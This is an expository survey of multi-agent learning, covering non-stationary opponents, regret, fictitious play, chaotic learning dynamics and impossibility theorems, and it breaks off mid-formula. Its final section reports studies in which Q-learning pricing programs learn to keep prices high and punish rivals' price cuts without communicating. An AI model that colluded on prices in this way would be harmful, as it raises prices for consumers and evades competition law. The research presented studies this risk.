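# Decision-making when other agents react and results do not repeat

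## Why the same action need not bring the same result again

Game theory and the study of multi-agent learning both deal with decisions in which an agent's result depends on other agents' actions as well as its own. An agent is anything that chooses actions and does better or worse as a result, such as a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. A shopkeeper who cuts prices will draw customers from the shop across the road if the owner there leaves prices alone, but will gain little if that owner cuts prices too. The gain from a first price cut is therefore weak evidence of what a second will bring, because the rival has seen the first and may be ready for the next.

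In an environment that does not react, an agent can try each action many times, average the payoffs and keep the action with the highest average. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes how other agents disrupt this method if they also adapt, because what the agent is trying to learn keeps changing. One of its examples is the protection of wildlife and fisheries, where attackers change their behaviour to make it hard for guards to predict.

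### Games, histories and strategies

In the simplest kind of game every agent picks an action at the same moment, and the joint action, meaning the combination of all their choices, determines what each one receives. The standard prisoner's dilemma has two agents with two actions each. The agent's own payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
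| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives an agent the best outcome against the others' given strategies. Here defection is each agent's best response to either action, since it yields 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. It is the only equilibrium in a single round, even though both agents would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

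In a repeated game, agents play the same game round after round. A strategy is then a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history (the record of all agents' actions so far). An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action. This strategy won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent playing grim trigger cooperates until the other agent defects once, and then defects forever. Both agents are adaptive because their behaviour depends on what the other agent did earlier. An agent that tosses a coin each round to decide whether to cooperate is stationary because its behaviour does not depend on the history.

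Repetition also changes which strategies are in equilibrium. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ. Against grim trigger, permanent cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) in expectation, while permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when δ is ½ or more, so two agents playing grim trigger are then in a Nash equilibrium and always cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, the threshold is ⅔. The punishment is lighter, since an agent that defects for 5 can regain the other's cooperation by accepting 0 in the next round.

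### The same payoffs from a reaction and from a coin

An agent that defects against tit-for-tat in the first round earns 5. If it keeps defecting, it earns 1 in every later round, because tit-for-tat copies its previous move. If it keeps defecting against the coin-tosser, it earns 5 or 1 at random in each round, and 3 on average. The first two rounds may well look identical in both cases, with a payoff of 5 followed by 1.

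Further trials help only against the coin. The average of a hundred defections against it will usually lie within about 0.4 of 3, cooperation will average about 1.5, and the agent will correctly conclude that it should defect. Suppose it tests tit-for-tat just as carefully, alternating for twenty rounds and starting with cooperation. All ten defections earn 5. The first cooperation earns 3 and the other nine earn 0, an average of 0.3. These results contain no noise, but the averages put the two actions in the wrong order. An agent that defects from then on earns 1 a round, whereas steady cooperation would have settled at 3. The agent has measured the payoff of defecting just after it cooperated and of cooperating just after it defected, but not the payoff of repeating either action.

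The usual yardstick in the theory of online learning has the same blind spot. External regret is the payoff an agent has lost against the best fixed action, supposing the others had behaved exactly as they did. If the agent played a_t in round t, the others played b_t, and u gives the agent's payoff, then external regret after T rounds is

$$R_T = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a, b_t) \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

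A no-regret learner is an agent whose external regret per round goes to zero. That is a sound aim against the coin-tosser, but it can mislead against tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30. Ten defections against the other agent's ten cooperations would have earned 50, so its external regret is 20. An agent that defects ten times earns only 14 but has an external regret of zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation when the other agent adapts, because the benchmark then depends on the agent's own actions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem and proposes a version of policy regret, the family of measures that count how the others would have reacted.

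### Four reasons for a different result

A payoff of 5 followed by a payoff of 1 can have several causes, and they call for different conduct.

The same action may bring a different result by chance, as a coin toss does, and then the remedy is more data. Or conditions may have changed for reasons unrelated to the agent. For example, readers lose interest in a news story as it ages, whatever a website recommended to them yesterday. Old observations then become less useful, so the agent should rely on recent ones, but it need not worry that its own experiments are causing the change.

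When other agents adapt, the agent's own earlier action is one reason the same action brings a different result. Against tit-for-tat, the damage is small and the agent can repair it. If the agent defects once and then cooperates, it gets 5 points and then 0, one point less than the 6 it would have got by cooperating twice, and the game then returns to where it was before the defection.

Some reactions cannot be undone. If the agent defects once against grim trigger, it earns 5 in that round and at most 1 in every later round. It will also never again observe what cooperation with this opponent is worth, which it may have wanted to measure.

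An agent that has just earned 5 and then 1 from two defections can learn more about its partner by cooperating twice. Tit-for-tat gives it 0 and then 3. Grim trigger gives it 0 and 0. The coin-tosser can give it any mixture of 3 and 0, so two rounds may not be enough to identify the partner. A partner that switched to permanent defection for its own reasons, regardless of what the agent did, also gives 0 and 0. The payoffs from this one game can't distinguish that partner from grim trigger, although the two cases have opposite implications for how to treat the next partner, since the agent could have kept earning 3 by not defecting only if it was playing against grim trigger.

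### Where the Markov assumption breaks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Its standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and rules for the reward and next state that each action brings. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that the model assumes the future depends only on the current state, not on earlier states and actions (the Markov property), and that transition probabilities and rewards stay constant over time. Under these conditions, Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, provably converges on the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers its learning rate suitably.

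With a second agent in the game, the reward depends on both agents' actions. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability p. The expected reward is then 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, for defection and 3p for cooperation. If p stays fixed, both values are constant and single-agent methods will learn them. If the other agent is learning and p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the expected reward for defection falls from 4.6 to 1.4, although the payoff table has not changed. In a game with several states, the transition probabilities that the first agent faces also change as the other agent learns.

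*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) uses repeated rock-paper-scissors to illustrate why the same action need not bring the same result again. One agent favours paper, so the second learns to favour scissors. The first then reacts to the growing number of scissors in its history, and so on. The two can keep adapting to each other endlessly, with every estimate of the other's play out of date by the time an agent acts on it.

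Tit-for-tat is fairly easy to model, because an agent playing against it can treat its own last action as the state. Defecting after cooperation then always earns 5, and defecting after defection always earns 1. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call tit-for-tat a stationary strategy because its rule does not change with time, even though its actions depend on the history. A learning agent can rarely be summarized so briefly, because its next action depends on estimates that it has built from its whole history and that other agents cannot see. Treating the whole history as the state restores the Markov property in principle if the other agent's learning rule is fixed. But no history occurs twice in one run of a game, so the agent would never see the result of the same action in the same state twice.

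Single-agent methods lose their guarantees among other learners, but this does not prove that they must do badly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues treat their use in such settings as a natural heuristic that can fail when the other agents choose their actions based on the history.

### Holmes and Moriarty

Other agents can make an agent's predictions fail even when there is no history. The economist Oskar Morgenstern made this point in 1928 with a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, and used it again with the mathematician John von Neumann in their founding book on game theory. Sherlock Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty has seen him leave and can follow in a special train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and each man must choose where to get off without knowing the other's choice. If they get off at the same station, Moriarty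 kills Holmes.

If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty can work this out and should then get off at Canterbury too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. If either man can work out a firm prediction of what he will do, he has a reason to do something else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern solved the problem by having each man choose his station at random. The economist Michael Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reprints their payoffs to Moriarty: 100 for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if Moriarty goes on to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes escapes through Dover. Holmes's payoffs are the same numbers with the sign reversed. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability p, Moriarty can expect 100p from Dover and 100(1 − p) − 50p, or 100 − 150p, from Canterbury. Holmes wants to make the larger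 of the two as small as possible, which happens when they are equal, at p = 0.4. Moriarty then expects 40 from either station, so he gains nothing by guessing. The same reasoning sends Moriarty to Dover with probability 0.6. Holmes then has a 48% chance of dying, a 16% chance of reaching the Continent, and a 36% chance of being left at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover.

A fair coin toss would not work for Holmes, because Moriarty could exploit it. In Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*, Holmes's expected payoff is −37.5 if both men toss fair coins, which is higher than the −40 he gets from the solution. But if Moriarty knew Holmes was tossing a coin, he would go to Dover, and Holmes's expected payoff would drop to −50.

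The 40/60 mixture protects Holmes from a Moriarty who reasons as well as he does, but it does not predict what Moriarty will do. If Holmes had reason to think Moriarty was more than 60% likely to go to Dover, he would do better to get off at Canterbury for certain, as he does in Conan Doyle's story. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves. Carter objects that this confuses odds with outcomes, since Holmes will either live or die, and argues that the story contains no mistake in game theory.

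### Choosing alone

Holmes and Moriarty cannot bargain with each other. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) built a general theory of such situations, in which each participant acts independently, without collaboration, communication or coalitions. Each agent chooses alone, using some model of how the others will respond. No contract binds the agents, and no one selects their joint action. An agent may still choose an action to influence the others' responses, for instance by committing itself before they move.

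"Non-cooperative" means that the agents have no agreements with each other. Their goals may still coincide, clash or partly overlap. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) distinguishes these three settings. Two agents who both play grim trigger, for example, cooperate in every round without having promised each other anything.

### Five ways of coping

What an agent can do depends first on whether it observes only its own rewards, the other agents' actions as well, or their payoffs too. It also depends on whether the others keep to one strategy, change slowly, or switch abruptly. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort several dozen algorithms into five groups by these features and by how each algorithm deals with change. They order the groups by the complexity of the assumptions, not by payoff.

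The crudest approach is to ignore the problem. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, the agent counts the other agent's past actions, treats the frequencies as fixed probabilities and plays a best response to them. This works against an agent that cooperates at random a quarter of the time, because the agent chooses defection, which has an average payoff of 2, over cooperation, which has 0.75. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues then let the other agent change to tit-for-tat. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the agent never switches to cooperation, because the expected payoff of defection, 1 + 4p, is larger than that of cooperation, 3p, for every estimated probability p that the other agent cooperates. The other agent answers each defection with defection, and the growing count of defections seems to confirm the agent's choice.

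A second group of algorithms reduces the influence of older observations, either by giving recent ones more weight or by continually adjusting the learning rate. WoLF-PHC, an extension of Q-learning, varies its learning rate and is designed to settle on a stationary strategy when both agents use it. Convergence is no longer guaranteed if the other agent learns by a different method.

An agent that knows what types of agent it may meet can prepare for them. Minimax-Q, for example, prepares for an agent that tries to keep its reward as low as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent might know that it faces either tit-for-tat or Pavlov, a rule that cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise. If the agent defects once by mistake, its best next action depends on which rule it faces. Against tit-for-tat, it should cooperate and earn 0 for one round,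 after which the other agent will cooperate again. Against Pavlov, it should defect once more, earn 1, and then cooperate, because Pavlov keeps defecting if the agent cooperates while Pavlov defects. Such methods are weak against an agent whose type is not on the list.

Methods in the fourth group start without a list and learn a model of the other agent from its behaviour. They typically assume that the agent keeps one strategy for a long time before switching, which leaves time to notice the switch and learn again. Some also store old models and recognise a strategy when it returns. None of these methods allow for another agent that is reasoning about them.

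The last group, which the survey calls theory of mind, does allow for it. The agent starts with some simple strategies that the other agent might expect from it (level 0), works out the other agent's best response to those (level 1), and then plays a best response to a mixture of the two levels. It can reason through more levels, but each takes more computation, and someone has to supply the level-0 strategies in advance. Most of the algorithms that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues list in this group also assume that the other agent, however cleverly it reasons, does not adapt during play. The agent must also reason to the right depth. For example, if Holmes gets off the train at Canterbury, he escapes if Moriarty chases him to Dover, but dies if Moriarty has thought one step further and gets off at Canterbury too.

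## What happens when every agent learns from past payoffs alone

The crudest way for an agent to deal with other agents' reactions is to ignore them. If every agent does this while it learns, each assumes that its environment is fixed, even though the others' behavior is changing. Mathematicians have studied this case since 1951, and many of their positive results concern averages over many rounds, not what the agents do in any single round.

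### Three learning rules

In fictitious play, if the other agent has played action b in n_t(b) of the first t rounds, the agent's next action is the best response to those frequencies:

$$a_{t+1} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{b} \frac{n_t(b)}{t}\, u(a,b).$$

The agent has to see the other's actions and know its own payoffs u, but it never uses the other's payoffs.

An agent using multiplicative weights randomizes, and gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, write the rule in terms of costs. If x_t(a) is the probability of action a in round t, and c_t(a) is what that action cost or would have cost, then

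$$x_{t+1}(a) = \frac{x_t(a)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_t(a)}}{\sum_{a'} x_t(a')\,(1-\varepsilon)^{c_t(a')}}.$$

The learning rate ε lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.1 and the agent starts out equally likely to play heads or tails. After one round in which heads would have lost 1 and tails nothing, the probability of heads falls from 50% to 47%. After ten such rounds in a row, it is 26%.

Independent Q-learning needs only the payoff r that the agent actually received. When action a in state s leads to state s′, the agent updates its estimate:

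$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future payoffs. The agent usually plays the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. With one state, γ = 0 and α = 0.1, an agent that estimates the value of defection at 3 and then earns 1 from it lowers its estimate to 2.8. The method is called "independent" because each agent runs its own copy as if there were no other agents. Simulations of price-setting programs often use it.

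### Ten rounds of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other agent if the coins agree and pays 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents show each side half the time. Suppose both agents use fictitious play, start with heads, and repeat their last action when heads and tails look equally good.

| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher | Winner | Matcher's heads–tails so far | Mismatcher's heads–tails so far |
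|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 1–0 | 1–0 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 2–0 | 1–1 |
| 3 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 3–0 | 1–2 |
| 4 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 3–1 | 1–3 |
| 5 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 3–2 | 1–4 |
| 6 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 3–3 | 1–5 |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 3–4 | 1–6 |
| 8 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 3–5 | 2–6 |
| 9 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 3–6 | 3–6 |
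| 10 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 3–7 | 4–6 |

The matcher switches to tails in round 4, because the mismatcher has shown tails twice and heads once. The mismatcher then loses four times in a row before it switches to heads, because it is still counting the matcher's heads from the first three rounds.

If they continue, the same pair of actions lasts for 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 rounds and so on. Each run is longer than the last but makes up a smaller share of the rounds played so far. The hundredth run lasts 198 rounds and ends in round 9,901, by which point each agent has shown heads between about 49% and 51% of the time. But each agent shows the same side for long stretches instead of choosing at random, so an outsider who noticed could win nearly every round.

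### What the averages guarantee

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the action frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-agent zero-sum game, where one agent gains what the other loses. They also do so in potential games, where, when one agent changes its action, a single function of the joint action changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, for example, the first agent to defect gains 2 and the second gains 1, so the function can be 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one agent defects and 3 when both do. Fictitious play converges to the maximum of this function, which is mutual defection, even though both agents would be better off if they both cooperated. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, note that convergence results typically cover only such special classes,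 along with two-agent games in which one agent has just two actions.

No-regret learners have a guarantee in every game, but it concerns a weaker kind of equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution σ over joint actions such that no agent would gain on average by replacing its own part with one fixed action. For an agent choosing a while the others choose b, this means that

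$$\sum_{a,b} \sigma(a,b)\,u(a,b) \;\ge\; \sum_{a,b} \sigma(a,b)\,u(a',b) \quad \text{for every fixed action } a',$$

and the same must hold for every other agent.

If σ is the share of past rounds in which each joint action occurred, then for the best fixed action a′, the right side minus the left is the agent's external regret per round. If this regret goes to zero for every agent, σ comes ever closer to satisfying the condition. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues call this a folk result. Bielawski and colleagues point out that multiplicative weights guarantees that regret per round goes to zero against arbitrary behaviour only if the learning rate shrinks towards zero. Fictitious play does not guarantee this, because an agent that can work out its counts can beat it in every round of matching pennies.

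In the standard prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out lasting cooperation. Every round of cooperation adds 1 or 2 to an agent's regret against always defecting, so a no-regret learner can cooperate in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. Two such learners each eventually earn about 1 per round.

### Why averages settle when play does not

Suppose both agents in matching pennies use multiplicative weights with very small steps. If the mismatcher shows heads more than half the time, the matcher raises its probability of heads. The mismatcher responds by moving towards tails, the matcher follows, and the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

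After one full circuit, the matcher's probability of heads is back where it began. Rounds in which heads did better raised it and rounds in which tails did better lowered it, so these changes must have cancelled out. That is only possible if the mismatcher showed heads half the time on average, which is the equilibrium frequency. With larger steps, the agents overshoot and spiral outwards. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites proofs that averages can converge while the underlying play diverges, repeats itself or is formally chaotic.

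Agents' average behavior can match an equilibrium even when their average payoffs do not. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, and each driver's delay in minutes equals the number of cars on the chosen road. If they split evenly, everyone is delayed 50 minutes. If 70 take the first road one day and 30 the next, that road still averages 50 cars a day, but the average delay rises to 58 minutes.

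Bielawski and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a large population choosing between two options whose costs rise with use. The agents use multiplicative weights with fixed learning rates, which can differ between agents. When the options have different cost functions and the agents adapt fast enough, the population's choices become chaotic. Average use still converges to its equilibrium value, but the population's average cost is higher than in equilibrium. This is a potential game, so even agents with closely aligned interests can fail to reach a stable outcome if they adapt too fast.

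### Cycles and chaos

Sometimes the averages also fail to settle. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed this for fictitious play in 1964, using a game with three actions per agent. In a common version, each agent picks 1, 2 or 3. The first agent earns 1 if the numbers match. The second agent earns 1 if its number is one step ahead of the first's, with 1 following 3. All other payoffs are 0. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents pick at random and each earn ⅓ on average.

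If both start with 1, the second agent moves on to 2, the first follows, the second moves on to 3, and so on round the circle. With the same rule for ties as before, the runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each run is roughly 1.5 times as long as the one before, so, unlike in matching pennies, the latest run always makes up about a third or more of all rounds so far. The second agent has chosen 2 in 13% of rounds after round 45 and in 42% after round 118, and this share never settles.

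Every round has a winner, so together the agents earn 1 a round, compared with ⅔ in equilibrium. If they played the six winning combinations equally often, each would earn ½ a round, while an agent who switched to always playing the same number would earn ⅓. That distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, although two agents randomizing independently could not produce it.

When agents learn from payoffs alone, rock-paper-scissors can lead to chaos, in which small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two agents who adjust their probabilities of playing each move in very small steps. A win pays 1 and a loss −1. A tie pays one agent a fixed amount at the other's expense, as when two broadcasters choose the same kind of programme and one makes it better. When ties paid nothing,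 the probabilities moved in regular loops. When ties paid 0.25, three of the five starting points in their table led to chaos, and at 0.5, four did. In the fastest case at 0.25, small differences doubled about every 14 units of the model's time.

Every path in this zero-sum version earned the equilibrium payoff on average, though with larger swings from step to step. Sato and colleagues argue that regular motion is a sign of crude learning, since anyone able to extrapolate could exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos is possible even when each agent has only two actions. *Coupled Replicator Equations* shows that when the agents' memories decay, the same family of learning models can also produce limit cycles, in which play settles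 into a repeating loop.

These examples could be oddities. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested this by generating two-agent games at random, with 50 actions for each agent. An agent keeps a score Q_i for every action i and updates it by

$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \text{expected payoff of } i \text{ in round } t,$$

then plays i with probability proportional to e^{βQ_i}. Here α is the rate of forgetting, and β is how strongly the agent favours actions with high scores. A third number, Γ, is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs: −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 if they are unrelated.

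Play settled down when the game was close to zero-sum and the agents forgot quickly. It cycled or became chaotic when payoffs were closer to uncorrelated and memories were long. In the most complex cases, the probability of an action could be high for a short burst and then fall as low as 10⁻⁷². When payoffs were positively correlated and memories were long, there were many stable points, and which one the agents reached depended on where they started.

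Agents can settle down without strongly favoring the actions that pay more. At a fixed point, the score of an action is its expected payoff divided by α, so the agent plays it with probability proportional to e^{(β/α) × payoff}. If α is large compared with β, all actions become almost equally likely, and the agents are stable partly because they hardly respond to payoffs.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends the model to more agents. As the number of agents grows, the range of settings in which play always reaches a single fixed point shrinks towards zero. This result comes from an approximation for games with very many actions, because the payoff tables soon become too large for simulation. With ten agents and ten actions each, the tables need a hundred billion entries.

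It is uncertain whether people are in the chaotic range. Galla and Farmer compared their model's settings with values that experimenters had fitted to human play and concluded that real decisions may well lie near or inside that range. But the fitted values vary widely between games, and most of the experiments used games with few actions. The model's payoffs also come in bursts that look like volatility in financial markets, though this resemblance is weak evidence that markets work the same way.

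### Limits on any learning rule

All three rules are uncoupled, meaning that an agent may respond to what everyone does and to its own payoffs, but not to the others' payoffs. In 2003, the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no deterministic uncoupled dynamics, in which the agents' current strategies determine how those strategies change, leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. An uncoupled agent must behave identically in any two games that differ only in the others' payoffs, and they found families of games in which no such behaviour leads to the equilibrium in every game in the family.

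Their 2006 paper shows that randomness and a little memory restore some of what is lost. In games with a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomizes), remembering the last two rounds is enough. An agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action was a best response to the others. Otherwise it picks at random. Once an equilibrium has occurred twice in a row, it lasts forever, and every other pattern eventually breaks up.

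One round of memory is not always enough for agents to reach a pure equilibrium. An agent that is already best-responding cannot tell whether the others are too, because it doesn't know their payoffs. It has to keep playing the same action in case they are all at an equilibrium, and if they aren't, this can prevent them from reaching one. This problem may be rare in large games. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are enough agents relative to the number of actions, a simple dynamic reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

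Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem leaves open whether agents could reach a Nash equilibrium if they knew each other's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) prove that even this knowledge would not always be enough. Their proof covers any deterministic rule that moves continuously from the current strategies to the next and stays put at every Nash equilibrium. They count a rule as converging if some measure of distance falls steadily outside the equilibria and is constant along each connected set of them.

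The counterexample is a game with three actions per agent whose equilibria form a closed loop. If every starting point flowed steadily into the loop, the dynamics would squeeze the whole space of strategies into a thin band around it. No continuous process can do this, because the space of strategies is solid and the band has a hole through it.

The theorem covers less than its title suggests, because games with a continuous loop of equilibria are rare, and a small change in the payoffs usually removes the loop. In games without such coincidences, a rule that chooses one equilibrium in advance and moves straight toward it does converge. Biggar and colleagues object that this is hardly learning, because computing the first step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and no known method finds one efficiently in all games. They conjecture that every rule that always converges has this problem,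 and prove it for two families of rules. They also explain why the standard kind of proof is unlikely to settle the general case.

Milionis and colleagues extend their result to approximate equilibria in a family of games that is not exceptional, but only for rules that stay put at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. Even a rule that repeatedly jumps to a random point will eventually come close to an equilibrium, though it can take exponentially long.

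### Getting the last round right

In zero-sum games, some learning rules make the play itself converge, not just its average. One family, optimistic mirror descent, uses the previous round's payoffs as a forecast of the next round's. Researchers have recently studied how much slower this convergence is when agents see only their own payoffs. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, measure the distance from equilibrium by the exploitability gap, the total the two agents could gain by best-responding to each other's current strategies.

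With averaged strategies, the gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2) after T rounds, so halving it takes 4 times as many rounds. For the strategies in use, Fiegel and colleagues prove that the gap's root mean square cannot be guaranteed to shrink faster than T^(−1/4). At that rate, halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The best earlier methods guaranteed a rate of T^(−1/8), which requires 256 times as many.

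Learning is slower because, in the games used for the proof, each agent learns less from its payoffs as the other approaches equilibrium. Once one agent plays its equilibrium mixture, the other's two actions have the same average payoff, so the other can no longer learn which to prefer. If the agents could see each other's actions, they could estimate the payoff table directly and recover the faster rate.

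Fiegel and colleagues also give two algorithms that match the limit up to logarithmic factors. In one, both agents explore in the same rounds, which requires them to share a random number at the start. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) extends the T^(−1/4) rate to games in which agents choose from a continuous range of actions.

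### How well simple rules describe people

Simple learning rules can predict people's choices better than equilibrium does. *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) reports a test on ten randomly selected games in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. The model was a randomized version of fictitious play that gives 45% of the weight to the latest payoff. Its settings came from a separate study of individual decisions, so nobody had tuned it to these games.

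The model predicted how a new pair would play about as well as the average behaviour of 16.7 other pairs in the same game. The equilibrium prediction was only as good as the average of 1.17 pairs, so watching two pairs play would have been more informative.

The rules describe people's choices less well when people see only the payoffs of the actions they chose. A simple learner that has had bad luck with a risky action tends to avoid it from then on, so it never gets the payoffs that would correct its low estimate of that action. People fall into this pattern much less often, apparently because they explore more when exploring is likely to be useful.

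The rules also fail when people have reason to influence each other. Erev and Roth describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both players gained 1 if they cooperated and lost 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 10 and the cooperator lost 10. Simple learning models predict that cooperation will decline with experience, but when people played 300 rounds in fixed pairs, cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. When the experimenter re-matched the same number of people at random within groups of four after every round, cooperation fell to 15%, much closer to what the models predict. A fixed partner can respond to a defection in the next round, but a re-matched player usually faces someone else.

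## Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

Q-learning programs can react to one another if each uses the last round's actions as its state. Economists have studied this mainly in how firms set prices. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between rivals, and programs that reach high prices without communicating make no agreement.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products and set their prices at the same moment in each period. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

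$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1}.$$

The 2 measures product quality, the 0.25 measures how different customers find the products, and the 1 stands for buying from neither firm. Each unit costs 1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

In the one-period Nash equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.223 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 from each. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each. If one cuts its price to 1.60 and the other does not respond, the firm that cut its price earns 0.355 and the other earns 0.225. Each firm is tempted to undercut the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the firms can cooperate to many different degrees.

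Each program chose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15 and the weight on future profit was 0.95. The probability of trying a random price in period t was e^(−0.000004t), which falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A session ended when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

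To compare outcomes, Calvano and colleagues use the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where π is the average profit per firm, π^N the profit in the one-period equilibrium and π^M the monopoly profit. Two firms that both charge 1.78 have a profit gain of 87%. The average over the 1,000 sessions of the main experiment was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. With three firms it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

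### A forced price cut

High prices might only mean that the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. They looked for such a scheme in two ways.

The first tests used programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, and programs that put little weight on future profit, for which later punishment matters little. Both kinds priced almost competitively. When the weight on future profit was 0.35, for example, the profit gain was only 16%, and the spacing of the 15 prices could by itself account for about 12%.

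The second test forced one program, after both had finished learning, to undercut the other for a single period. Both then followed their learned strategies again. The other program cut its own price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to undercut made less profit than it would have by keeping its price unchanged.

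After a small forced price cut, both programs then charged even less than the forced price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd if the programs were only drifting back to their earlier prices.

### High prices without punishment

Learners that remember nothing can also cooperate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, give two memoryless Q-learners $2 each, which they can keep or invest in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, and the agents split it equally. If g is 1.8, each agent ends with $3.60 when both invest and $2 when neither does. If only one invests, it ends with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Keeping the money always pays 20 cents more, yet in simulations the agents invest most of the time.

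While both agents invest, each has a high estimate for investing. Occasionally an agent keeps its money at random and gets $3.80, so its estimate for keeping gradually rises above its estimate for investing. The agent switches to keeping, and its partner soon does the same. Keeping now pays only $2, and the estimate for it falls quickly because both agents keep in almost every period. They rarely invest, so the estimate for investing stays near its old value. Before long it is the higher of the two again, and both agents return to investing.

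Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their errors move together because each agent's payoff depends on both actions. For agents that start with identical estimates, a continuous-time approximation shows that this cooperation can last only if the share of random actions is below

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}},$$

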